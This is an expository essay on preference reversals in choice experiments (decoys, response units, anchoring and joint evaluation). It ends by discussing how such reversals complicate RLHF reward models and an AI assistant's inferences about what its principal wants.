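| True values also lie symmetrically around their average | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

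Even under the strictest assumptions, 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the newer ones were statistically compatible with stable preferences. This greatly weakens the usual argument that the reversals are too lopsided to be noise.

But these tests are easy to pass, especially with only around 100 or 160 participants per experiment, so they would miss many real violations. The rejections are also more frequent than chance would produce. If stability and the strictest assumptions held in every experiment, the tests should reject them in at most about 5% of the earlier experiments, or about 16. The observed rate was 20%, or about 65.

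Those extra rejections could still be due to the assumptions. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an example in which people choose between a sure $12 and a 30% chance of $100. The group contains four equally common types of people, whose attitudes to risk are spread evenly around an average. Each type has a stable preference, and the errors are balanced but affect how good an option seems rather than its value in dollars. With suitable errors, 62.5% of the group choose the $12, but only 37.5% favour it in their valuations. The strictest assumptions rule out this result, but they do not hold here because evenly spread risk attitudes do not make the strength of people's preferences between the two options evenly spread.

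### Where the 1990 results fall

In the 1990 experiment, people chose the P-bet 74% of the time and priced it higher 34% of the time. The permitted ranges were worked out for a bet and a sure sum, but O'Donoghue and colleagues show in an appendix that the same ranges apply to two bets. The difference between a person's certainty equivalents for the two bets replaces the difference between the sure sum and the value of the single bet.

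Under the weakest assumptions, the two shares can differ by up to 50 points, so balanced errors could explain the 40-point difference. If everyone's errors also follow the same distributions, at least 37% would have to price the P-bet higher when 74% choose it, and the 1990 figure is just below this. The strictest assumptions require both shares to be on the same side of 50%, and the 1990 figure is clearly outside that range.

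But these totals pool 24 separate results, and pooling can push a total outside the two narrower ranges even when each result is inside them. Suppose for half the pairs of bets, 95% of people choose the P-bet and 55% price it higher, while for the other half these shares are 45% and 5%. Each set of pairs satisfies even the strictest assumptions, but the pooled shares are 70% and 30%, which fall outside both narrower ranges. Only the widest range strictly applies to pooled totals, and the 1990 totals lie within it.

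Someone who attributes the reversals to noise can therefore accept the 45% and 4% without giving up stable preferences. But they have to assume either that people who prefer the P-bet tend to be noisy in their pricing and people who prefer the $-bet tend to be noisy in their choices, or that the mix of results across different bets happened to produce the totals. The totals alone don't rule out either assumption, but overpricing of the $-bet is a simpler explanation.

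### Following the same people across both tasks

Researchers can test for stability much more strictly when they know both the choice and the valuation of each person. O'Donoghue and colleagues could do this with the newer experiments, which contain 68,448 such pairs of answers in 84 groupings, with about 815 people in each on average. Everyone in a grouping valued the same thing, but people faced different offers when choosing.

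Suppose people price a bet at $9 on average, and each person then chooses between the bet and $5, $7, $9 or another sure amount. If preferences are stable and both values and errors are normally distributed, half the people offered $9 should take it. More noise in choices makes the share taking the money rise more gradually as the offers increase, but doesn't change the offer at which it reaches half. If half the people offered $7 take it, people are more cautious when they choose than when they set prices, valuing the bet at $2 less.

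The researchers rejected the hypothesis that these two points coincide in 65 of the 84 groupings with one method of estimation and 69 with another, or roughly 80%. The results that had mostly passed the earlier test therefore mostly failed this one. To describe the size of the differences, they considered people who value a bet at exactly the group's average and are then offered that sum. Let μ<sub>v</sub> be the average valuation, μ<sub>c</sub> the sum at which half the group would choose the safe option, and V the spread that remains in people's choices once their valuations are known. Then:

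chance of choosing the safe option = Φ((μ<sub>v</sub> − μ<sub>c</sub>) / V)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. If preferences are stable, the two averages are equal, so the chance is 50%.

The estimated chance departed from 50% in both directions. When people compared a sure sum with a bet with two possible outcomes, they were more cautious in choosing than in valuing, and the estimated chance averaged 62% or 63%, depending on the method. They were more cautious in valuing when the bet had three possible outcomes, and the average was 37% or 42%. Comparisons between two bets showed no consistent direction. Overall, choices were more cautious in about half the groupings.

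O'Donoghue and colleagues say this challenges the accepted view that people are more cautious when they choose. The data as a whole do challenge it, but most of these tasks differ from pricing P-bets and $-bets. By their description, people stated the sure sum that was as good as a bet in only five of the 84 groupings. The other 79 were matching tasks in which people filled in a missing prize. Scale compatibility does not imply that every such task should make people bolder. The results do show that no single rule, such as "people are more cautious when they choose", covers every disagreement between choices and valuations.

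The rejections also depend on the assumption that values and errors are normally distributed. But the valuations were skewed. Their differences from the group averages had a median of $2.77, rather than the zero expected from a symmetric distribution. With this skew, the average valuation needn't be the sum at which half the group would take the safe option, even if everyone has a stable preference. Some of the 65 or 69 rejections may therefore be due to the shape of the distribution.

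Two further checks rely less on exact distributions. When an offer made the safer option more attractive than the average valuation implied, 64.5% of people chose it, compared with 36.4% when the offer made it less attractive, as expected if choices and valuations reflect the same preferences.

The other check used 3,280 answers from people whose own valuation was within one row of the offer, which means they had said the options were about equally good. If only noise were involved, fewer than half of these people should take an offer below the group's average valuation, since their own valuations are probably too low by chance. But 55.1% chose the safer option when the offer was below the average. When it was above the average, 63.4% did, as expected. This lean towards the safer option in both cases looks more like a systematic difference between the tasks than like noise.

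### Asking for chances or days instead of dollars

Shubatt and Yang tested their prediction about a change of units on both bets and delayed payments. The first experiment gave 151 people three P-bets, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, and three $-bets, such as a 19% chance of $23.50. All six had average payoffs between $4.41 and $4.50. Six more bets had the same chances but prizes 1.6 times as large. Everyone made 16 choices between pairs of bets and valued all 12 bets using price lists. The researchers randomly assigned people to value the bets either in money or as an equally good chance of winning a fixed prize.

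People chose the P-bets well over half the time, but those who valued the bets in money gave the $-bets higher values on average. Those who valued them in chances of winning gave the P-bets higher values, consistent with the choices.

The second experiment, with 152 people, had the same design but used payments such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. People mostly chose the earlier payments, yet the later ones received higher values when priced as money received today. Other participants said what delay would make a fixed payment, such as $27.50, as good as each option. A shorter delay meant a higher value, and these participants valued the earlier payments more.

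The medians show almost the same pattern as the averages. When people gave valuations in money, the median favoured the $-bet or the later payment in almost every comparison. When they used other units, it favoured the P-bet or the earlier payment in every comparison. A few people with very high prices can't have caused this pattern. It also counts against models like Pavlo Blavatskyy's, in which the median valuation has to favour the option that most people choose.

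However, individuals may still contradict themselves even when the reversal disappears in the aggregate. A majority can favour the P-bet in both tasks while many people reverse in each direction. In Butler and Loomes's experiment, for example, nonstandard reversals became more common when people answered in probabilities.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, probabilities don't measure preferences accurately either, because they distort the answers in the opposite direction. For someone who cares only about average payoffs, a 94% chance of $4.75 is worth an 18.6% chance of $24. But the bet is hard to compare with small chances of $24, so the answer should move up towards the middle of a list that runs to 94%. A 19% chance of $23.50 is also worth about an 18.6% chance of $24, but the comparison is easy and the list runs only to 19%. The model therefore implies that probabilities make the P-bets look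 too good. The valuations agree with the choices partly because this distortion favours the bets that people choose anyway.

### How uncertain people felt

Shubatt and Yang also asked participants how uncertain they were about their valuations. Their explanation implies that $-bets are harder to value in money and P-bets are harder to value in chances of winning. It implies a corresponding pattern for later and earlier payments.

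| Options | Units of the answer | Uncertainty about $-bets or later payments, compared with P-bets or earlier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | money | 56% higher |
| Bets | chance of winning | 16% lower |
| Delayed payments | money today | 10% higher |
| Delayed payments | length of the wait | 32% lower |

All four differences are in the expected direction, although the 10% difference is not statistically significant. Among people who answered in money, those with above-median uncertainty also made more standard reversals, by 15.6 percentage points for bets and 16.2 for the corresponding reversals between delayed payments. The evidence is borderline for bets (p = 0.065) and only slightly stronger for delayed payments (p = 0.042).

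These measurements support the view that difficulty has something to do with the reversals. Scale compatibility does not obviously explain why people would feel less sure about the $-bet when answering in dollars and more sure when answering in probabilities. But nobody manipulated how uncertain people felt separately from the units. People who found the task confusing may have both reported more uncertainty and contradicted themselves more, without one causing the other.

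### How each view explains the change of units

The result is easy to explain if people construct their preferences. Scale compatibility implies that answering in probabilities should favour the P-bets and answering in lengths of time should favour the earlier payments. On the strong version of this view, none of the resulting rankings is more genuine than the others, and the probability answers agree with the choices only because people happen to give the odds a lot of weight in both.

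Someone who believes in a stable preference can no longer easily explain the results by balanced noise. They would have to assume that the people who prefer the P-bets are erratic when they answer in money, and that this changes when the units change. A stable preference with predictable biases fits the results much better, which is how Shubatt and Yang interpret them.

Supporters of the discovered preference hypothesis can argue that the participants had too little practice to know what they wanted. The experiment doesn't test this, because it had no rounds of feedback. If the hypothesis is right, people who practise in money and people who practise in probabilities should end up ranking the bets the same way.

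Another experiment by Shubatt and Yang gives some reason to think that scale compatibility is not the whole explanation. They had 302 people value single options with prizes of $9, $18 or $27. One group saw bets with a 3% to 97% chance of winning and named the sure sum they considered as good as each bet. They valued the bets above their average payoff when winning was unlikely and below it when winning was likely. A second group saw sure sums and named the chance of winning the prize that would make a bet equally good. They were more cautious than the first group when the chances were low and less cautious when the chances were high.

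Extra weight on probability can explain only the first half of this difference. A sure sum has the highest possible probability, so people who give probability more weight should demand a better chance of winning before giving up the sure sum, whether it is small or large. A pull towards the middle of the list explains both halves, because it raises low answers and lowers high ones. Scale compatibility may still contribute to the reversals, but it would not produce this pattern on its own.

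### An experiment that would set the explanations against each other

Both explanations predict the same result in the change-of-units experiment, because the researchers changed the units and the difficulty of the comparisons together. An experimenter could instead keep the answers in dollars and change only which bet is hard to value, for example by asking what prize, won with a 19% chance, would be as good as each bet.

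If people are asked what prize, at a 19% chance, would be as attractive as the $-bet, which offers a 19% chance of $23.50, the answer is plainly $23.50. When they are asked the same about the P-bet, which offers a 94% chance of $4.75, they have to weigh a much lower chance of winning against a much larger prize. If the dollar scale gives prizes extra weight, they should accept a fairly small prize. With the contingent weighting model's illustrative weight of 1.05 on the prize, they would answer about $22, which would rank the P-bet below the $-bet. If difficulty instead pulls answers towards the middle of a list running from $0 to $100, the answer for the P-bet should rise well above $23.50, which would rank the P-bet higher.

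Similarly, in 35 of the 84 groupings of newer data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyse, people compared two bets and gave the missing prize for the riskier one. These comparisons showed no consistent difference from choices, which doesn't clearly favour either explanation. But the original researchers weren't trying to distinguish between the explanations, and a proper test would also compare short lists with long ones.

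An experiment like this could identify what distorts the valuations without showing that people have a stable ranking to distort. To test whether they do, researchers could estimate each person's ranking from her choices and money prices, correct for the biases they had found, and predict how she would rank new bets in units she had not yet used. They could then compare these predictions with those of a model that gives her a separate ranking for each kind of question. If the single ranking predicted her answers at least as well, there would be good reason to think that she had it before the experiment. If it did clearly worse, it would be hard to say which of her rankings was the real one and which were distortions of it.

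## How the other options and numbers on display change the answer

The experiments described so far mostly kept the options the same and changed the question. In other experiments, researchers ask everyone to choose, or ask everyone for a price, and change what else people can see while they answer. Since the response format stays the same, it can't cause any differences in the answers.

### What a stable ordering forbids

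Suppose a woman has a fixed ranking of flights and books the highest-ranked one on offer. Given a cheap flight and a fast one, she picks the fast one. If the airline adds a third flight, she may switch to that, but she won't switch to the cheap flight, because it is still below the fast one in her ranking. The same is true of everyone else with a stable ranking. A new option can take customers away from the old ones but can't send customers to them, so no old option's share can rise. Choice theorists call this condition regularity. If A is an option set and B is a larger set that contains everything in A, then for any option x in A:

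share choosing x from A ≥ share choosing x from B

The invented figures below show how many of 100 people pick each flight.

| Flights on display | Cheap flight ($200, 9 hours) | Fast flight ($350, 5 hours) | Third flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only these two | 50 | 50 | – |
| Plus a flight for $330 that takes 5.5 hours | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| Plus a flight for $400 that takes 5 hours | 36 | 62 | 2 |

In the second row, the cheap flight moves well ahead of the fast one because many people who would have chosen the fast flight chose the new one, which resembles it. Nobody needs to have changed their mind about the first two flights. If each person has a stable ordering, adding a third flight can't reverse anyone's ranking of the first two, but it can reverse which of them more people choose.

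The last row violates regularity, which could not happen if each person chose by a stable ranking of the flights. At least 12 people who would otherwise have booked the cheap flight book the fast one because they can also see a flight that is no faster and costs $50 more.

To explain the last row, a defender of stable preferences has to assume errors that depend on which options are offered. The usual kind of noise, in which a woman's valuations vary from day to day but in the same way whatever else is on offer, isn't enough. She still has a complete ranking on any given day, and the argument applies to each day's ranking.

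### A third option that nobody wants

In 1977 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce called regularity the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto note his remark in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), then report an experiment that refuted regularity. In it, 153 business students chose among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, with each option described by two numbers.

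In one of the beer problems, the first six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, the second cost $2.60 and was rated 70, and the third cost $1.80 and was rated 40. The third was clearly worse than the first, which cost the same, but not clearly worse than the second, which cost more. Researchers call an option like the third a decoy, the option that clearly beats it the target, and the remaining option the competitor.

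Adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices by 9.2 percentage points on average, although the decoy itself received only 2%. This increase, called the attraction effect, was larger for one of the cars, whose share rose from 44% to 66%.

The effect was smaller when Huber and colleagues followed individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. They picked the same option as before in 432 of 552 cases. In 69 cases, they had picked the target when the decoy was there and the competitor when it wasn't, and in 40 cases they had done the reverse. If those 40 switches had unrelated causes, and 40 of the 69 did too, the decoy accounts for about 29 switches, or 5% of all cases. The students may have remembered their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

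One possible explanation is that the decoy changes how large a difference looks. When the only ratings on display are 50 and 70, the cheaper beer is at the bottom of the range. A decoy rated 40 extends the range to 30 points, which may make the 20-point gap look smaller. If this were the explanation, a decoy rated 30 should have worked even better, but on average the two kinds of decoy were equally effective, at about 13 points.

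Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggested instead that people who can't decide look for an option they could justify. A decoy gives them an argument for the target that doesn't depend on taste. To test this, he told some of his 372 students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to defend them, and promised the others confidentiality. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among the students who expected to be evaluated. Across both groups, 31% chose a $1.90 beer over a better one at $2.80 when there was no decoy. That share rose to 43% with a decoy that was worse than the $1.90 beer, and fell to 19% with one that was worse than the $2.80 beer.

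This result fits the view that people construct preferences, since the decoy gives them a new reason to choose one of the options. It is not conclusive, because students who expect an audience may pick what they think will look sensible to others, regardless of what they would like to drink.

### The option in the middle

Simonson also predicted that people would favour an option that lies between two others (the compromise effect), since a compromise is easy to defend when one doesn't know which attribute matters more. On average, an option's share was about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was at one end. Unlike the attraction effect, the compromise effect was hardly any stronger (2.6 points) among students who expected to justify their choices.

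In his clearest example, students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding and one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. Some students also read about an unavailable 10-hour battery that never corroded, and 66% of them chose the 12-hour battery. Others read about an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% chance of corroding, and only 40% of them chose the 12-hour one. Nobody could choose the unavailable batteries, so the difference can't have come from students picking them instead of one of the other two.

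The compromise effect doesn't always violate regularity. Simonson's students also chose between televisions that cost $350 and $299, together with either a better one for $503 or a worse one for $146:

| Third television | Chose the $350 television | Chose the $299 television |
|---|---|---|
| $503 | 51% | 23% |
| $146 | 43% | 48% |

If 52% of the students would have chosen the $350 television and 48% the $299 one with only those two on display, adding the third raised neither share. Stable rankings could therefore produce these figures, but only if about a quarter of the students preferred both the $503 television and the $299 one to the one priced between them, and few people rank televisions that way. Regularity is a weak condition, because behaviour can satisfy it and still be hard to reconcile with any plausible set of stable preferences.

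### Pictures and tastes instead of numbers

The attraction effect became a standard example in marketing courses, and researchers reported it in many settings, including bets, consumer products, judgments of size, and the behaviour of slime moulds (Farmer et al., 2016). But most product studies described every option with two numbers, whereas shoppers rarely see a television's picture quality as a score.

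Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran dozens of tests to see whether the attraction effect depends on describing the options with numbers. They found the effect in four of five tests with purely numerical descriptions, and in two of five where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers. They didn't find it in any of 27 tests with at least one attribute that people could see, taste or read about without a number.

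One of their experiments used the same bets in both formats. The 791 participants chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy with a 28% chance of $30. When the chances appeared as percentages, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 bet from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. People are unlikely to have missed that the decoy was worse, since it offered the same chance of a smaller prize. Even without the decoy, the wheels made the riskier bet more popular, which is a reason to doubt that people simply report preferences they already have.

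Some decoys even seemed to make people less likely to choose the target. When Frederick and colleagues offered cherry and grape drinks, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share choosing the normal grape one from 53% to 39%, although the drop was borderline statistically significant. A similar result with pictures of television screens disappeared when they repeated the study with about 4,000 people.

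A well-known example involving magazine subscriptions also failed to replicate. In the original experiment, some of the 59 business students could choose a pointless "decoy" option, a print-only subscription for $125, the same price as print and web together. With the decoy on the list, 72% chose the combined subscription, compared with 43% without it. In two much larger repetitions, the share was slightly lower with the decoy than without it.

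Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect and got 11 reliable results. That is more than the five or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold if there were never any effect, but well below what they expected given the sizes of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions again made the effect much smaller.

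Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy should have little effect on people who clearly prefer one of the two main options, and that its influence depends on weak prior preferences (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). This matters for the choice of drinks, because a group that splits evenly between grape and cherry may still consist mostly of people with firm tastes. The reply works less well for the bets, because the researchers changed only how they displayed the chances. For the reply to apply there, a shaded wheel would have to give people firmer preferences than a percentage does.

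The attraction effect doesn't seem to require numbers either. The research group Aviz, in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), showed people the options as dots on a scatterplot and found good evidence of the effect in two of three experiments. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, found it in ethical dilemmas, including some with attributes that weren't given as numbers. In one experiment, people chose among disaster rescue plans with the same probabilities and outcomes as bets from an earlier study, and the pattern of choices was nearly identical.

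The size of the effect varied across their other dilemmas, partly because people disagreed about how to rank the levels of an attribute. An option is a decoy only for someone who thinks it is worse than the target. Nearly everyone agrees that a rating of 40 is worse than 50, but researchers have to guess which film or fruit people will consider worse, and some of the null results may come from wrong guesses.

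In their review *The Elusiveness of Context Effects in Decision Making* (2021), Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth explain many of the conflicting results by how concrete the attributes are, how the options are arranged on the page or screen, and how long people deliberate. So there is good evidence that decoys can change choices between abstractly described options, but much less that they regularly do so in shops. The laboratory results still matter to the debate about preferences, because people with stable rankings shouldn't violate regularity there either. But if people constructed every preference from whatever was on display, decoys should work much more widely than they do.

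### One at a time or side by side

In the usual experiments with a P-bet and a $-bet, people see the bets together when they choose and one at a time when they set prices. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) separated this difference from the change in response format by asking for the same kind of judgment in both situations. He calls judging options side by side "joint evaluation" and judging them one at a time "separate evaluation".

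In a problem that Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes, one music dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and is like new. Hsee's participants said how much they would pay:

| | 20,000 entries, torn cover | 10,000 entries, like new |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one dictionary | $20 | $24 |
| Saw both dictionaries | $27 | $19 |

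Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they do know a torn cover is a defect. When people judge each dictionary separately, the cover therefore has more influence on the price. When they see the dictionaries side by side, they can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other, and they give this more weight.

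This reversal is easy to reconcile with a stable preference. A woman may have wanted a comprehensive dictionary all along but not known how many entries that meant. Seeing the second dictionary helps her judge this, so the price she would pay changes, just as it would if a shop assistant had told her the usual number of entries.

A later experiment is harder to explain in this way. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinnerware set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set contained the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones, and a buyer could throw the broken ones away. People who saw both sets favoured the larger one, but people who saw only one seem to have judged it by its overall condition.

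People who saw only the damaged set didn't need to know anything about dinnerware to see that extra plates are worth having. They may have taken the breakages as a sign that the rest was fragile, but the people who saw both sets could have drawn the same conclusion. More likely, people judge a complete set and a damaged one in different ways, and the number of usable pieces becomes important only when they can compare it with another set's.

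Joint evaluation is a reliable guide to what people want only if the difference they see side by side will still matter to them afterwards. It helps with the dictionary because the number of entries will matter when the buyer looks something up. But someone who compares two televisions in a shop may pay $200 for a slightly sharper picture and never notice the difference at home, where there is only one.

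### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

An anchor, or starting number, can influence how much people are willing to pay for a product even when the number has nothing to do with it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would pay it for each of several products. The students then named the highest price they would pay for each. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

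Nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better-rated of two wines. In another experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise, and some considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, while others considered 50 cents. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for various lengths of time. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average and the others for about 40, but both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

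Orderly answers like these are not evidence that a preference existed before the question. Suppose one student first considers 10 cents, then asks for 20, 30 and 45 cents to hear a noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Another first considers 50 cents, then asks for 40, 60 and 90 cents. Each student asks for more money to hear a longer noise, and an economist who saw only one student's answers could draw a smooth curve of that student's dislike of noise. But if the experimenter offers 60 cents for the longest noise, the first student accepts and the second refuses. They might have given each other's answers if each had first considered the other's number.

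To produce such a pattern, the students needed only to know that they prefer a short noise to a long one and to have a first price to keep the others consistent with. Their preference for the shorter noise is real, and the anchor didn't create it. They seem to have lacked an exchange rate between noise and money. This is close to David Krantz's suggestion that people's orderings may be partial. The pattern is also a problem for the discovered preference hypothesis, because people could become more consistent with practice by remembering their earlier answers.

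The size of the original effect is doubtful, however. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for bets. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large sample whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and this had no detectable effect on the prices people named afterwards. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect across many studies of buying and selling prices.

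The evidence therefore suggests that displayed numbers can influence prices, but it doesn't support the claim that social security digits routinely triple them. Arbitrary anchors are also unlikely to cause standard preference reversals, given the weak results for bets. People may still start from a $-bet's own prize when they price it, as Slovic and Lichtenstein proposed in 1968, because the prize is relevant to what the bet is worth.

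### What people may learn from the display

Some of these effects could be reasonable responses to information. Suppose a woman wants binoculars of average quality but doesn't know how much magnification that means. If a shop stocks three models, she may infer that the middle one suits the typical customer. When the shop replaces the weakest model with one stronger than the other two, the model that used to be the strongest becomes the middle one, and she chooses it instead. She still wants average quality, but her belief about which binoculars have it has changed.

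Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer measured how much this explains in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), using products such as binoculars, air conditioners and running shoes. They asked people where they thought the products on display stood in the wider market, and used the answers to calculate how far choices would shift if people were only making such inferences. The predicted shift was about two thirds of the average effect they observed. This is strong evidence that these inferences matter for products whose quality people find hard to judge, but they don't explain the remaining third of the effect.

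Popularity is another possible clue. Huber and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed every beer on the list had buyers. Someone who believes people buy the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40 may conclude beer drinkers care more about low prices than she had thought.

Simonson gave his students less reason to draw such conclusions by telling them the range of each attribute across the whole market, such as 6 to 98 functions for calculators, so they didn't have to guess it from the three calculators in front of them. The attraction and compromise effects still appeared. He also mentions two studies in which people chose bets, played one of them for money, and still showed the attraction effect. Someone who knows a bet's prize and the chance of winning it learns nothing more about the bet from seeing a worse one beside it.

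But she may be unsure how the bets compare in value to her, and so rely on a comparison that seems easy. Shubatt and Yang apply their theory of comparison difficulty to decoys. Suppose a person thinks that each of three options is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her. She can't compare A with B or C, but she can see that B is better than C. The better of two such options is worth about 67 on average, while her best guess for A is still 50. She should choose B, although A may be worth more to her. If C weren't there, she would have no reason to favour either A or B. Her errors depend on which options are offered, so her choices can violate regularity even if her values are stable.

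This account fits several limits of the attraction effect. A decoy should matter little when people can easily compare the two main options, which agrees with Huber, Payne and Puto's reply to their critics, or when people can't tell which option the decoy is inferior to. The account doesn't explain as easily why the decoy failed with the probability wheels, since people could see that $30 is less than $33. Nor does it explain why a weak grape drink might put people off grape. If the reason is that the weak drink made them expect less of the normal one, the theory needs an independent way to predict whether a bad option will make a similar one look better or worse.

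The calculation also assumes that the three options are unrelated. In an experiment, the researcher usually creates the decoy, C, by making a worse version of B. B would then be better than C whether B was excellent or terrible, so the comparison is no evidence that B is better than A. A participant who knew this should ignore the decoy. A shopper faces a similar problem if the shop added the third option to make another one look good.

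So even if people are making inferences, it matters whether the inferences are sound. The woman who sees both dictionaries learns something about how many entries a dictionary can have, and she would have no reason to change her answer if someone explained the experiment to her. Someone who picks the 28% chance of $33 because it beats a 28% chance of $30 has learned nothing about how it compares with a 73% chance of $12. If that person has a stable preference between the $33 and $12 bets, the decoy has made their answer a less reliable guide to it.

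## What an AI system learns when it asks its principal a question

An assistant that asks its principal which of two plans she wants needs some theory of how her answer relates to her wants. The simplest one is the readout assumption, which can be written as a formula. Before anyone asks, each option x is worth some amount u(x) to her. When she answers a question of form q, such as a choice or a price, she behaves as if each option were worth

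u(x) + e<sub>q</sub>(x),

where the second term is a random error. In a choice, she picks the option with the highest total. If the assistant asks what price would make two plans equally good, she names the price at which their totals are equal.

As in the noise models, the errors can depend on the form of the question but have to be balanced, so that they don't consistently favour one option. But her values, u, don't depend on the question, q, and one plan's value doesn't change when the assistant adds another plan to the list.

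### The same assumption in reward models

Developers rely on this assumption on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

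The usual formula for the scores comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If r is the score of a response, then

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. Each comparison in the training data adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the total penalty small. If 75 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting lead for A is about 1.10 points.

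This is the readout formula with r in place of u and a particular distribution for the errors. The score of A has no term for the form of the question or for the other response on the screen.

Developers who fit the formula to paired choices make an extra assumption when they treat the scores as a measure of what people want, rather than only as a way to predict paired choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, calls this the assumption of "method-independent" preferences, since it implies that different framings and contexts would all yield the same values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, similarly describe a strong assumption that the interface either does not matter or already brings out people's stable preferences. In their experiments, people compared routes taken by a simulated vehicle, and changing only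 the question shifted the answers in some settings.

The assumption fails in the following invented case. Suppose 75% of people choose response A over B, but only 30% score A higher when they rate the responses separately. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of answer, A wins 52.5% of the time in its data, and the model scores A only 0.10 points above B. Its scores suggest that people are almost indifferent, although they clearly favor A when choosing and B when rating.

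### What more answers can fix

If noise is the only problem, more answers help. Suppose the principal prefers plan A but picks it only 60% of the time because she makes mistakes. One answer is weak evidence, but a majority of 101 independent answers would favour A about 98% of the time. An assistant couldn't ask her 101 times, but it could combine her answers to many related questions, much as a reward model combines the choices of many annotators. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the condition for this to work is that each answer is a noisy sample of the same stable target.

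Reward models can tolerate a good deal of random error. If a fraction s of the answers flip at random, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. When p is above one half and s is below it, this probability is closer to one half than p but still above it, so the same response is still more likely to win. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a large set of comparisons, the accuracy of a small reward model fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

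Repeating a question does not remove bias caused by its format. Suppose the principal really prefers plan B, but the format leads her to pick plan A 60% of the time. After 101 answers, the assistant will almost certainly conclude that she prefers A, and it will be more confident than it was after one. Asking in a different format might reveal a contradiction, but the assistant would still have to work out which format to trust.

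Format effects mostly reverse close decisions, as the contingent weighting model implies, and errors in those decisions seem to harm a reward model most. When Wu flipped 30% of labels at random, his small reward model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 20% of test pairs. When he instead flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs that were closest in score, it disagreed on 40%.

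The third possibility is that she had no ordering of the two plans before the assistant asked. More answers would then help the assistant predict how she responds to that question, but they couldn't bring its estimate closer to an earlier preference, because she had none. The questions may also change what the assistant is trying to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that eliciting a preference is an intervention in how it forms. If so, her later answers may agree with her first because she formed a preference when she gave that first answer.

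The assistant can't tell from its principal's answers alone whether the question's format distorted an existing preference, which would leave a bias to correct, or whether the principal had no preference before being asked.

### Two hosting plans

Suppose an assistant has to buy web hosting for a woman who runs an online shop, and her instructions don't cover how much reliability is worth. It has found two plans:

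| | Cost per year | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable plan | $90,000 | 2 hours |
| Cheap plan | $30,000 | 12 hours |

The reliable plan costs $60,000 more and avoids ten hours of downtime. If the assistant asks her to choose, she takes the reliable plan. Under the readout assumption, and leaving errors aside, avoiding an hour of downtime must be worth more than $6,000 to her.

Suppose the assistant instead asks what price would make the reliable plan exactly as good as the cheap one, and she says $50,000. That is $20,000 more than the cheap plan for ten hours less downtime, or $2,000 an hour. The reliable plan actually costs $40,000 more than the price she named, so on this answer the assistant should buy the cheap one. People's answers about the two Israeli road-safety programmes conflicted in the same way.

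The assistant may also use what it has inferred in decisions she never sees. A backup service costs $12,000 a year and would prevent three hours of downtime, or $4,000 an hour. The assistant buys the backup if it asked her the choice question, but not if it asked the price question.

Asking both questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the assistant starts with no estimate of the value of an hour and treats both answers as noisy, with a standard deviation of $20,000 in each comparison. Its best estimate is then about $4,600 an hour, so it buys the backup. At that rate ten hours are worth only $46,000, so it also buys the cheap hosting plan, even though she explicitly chose the reliable one.

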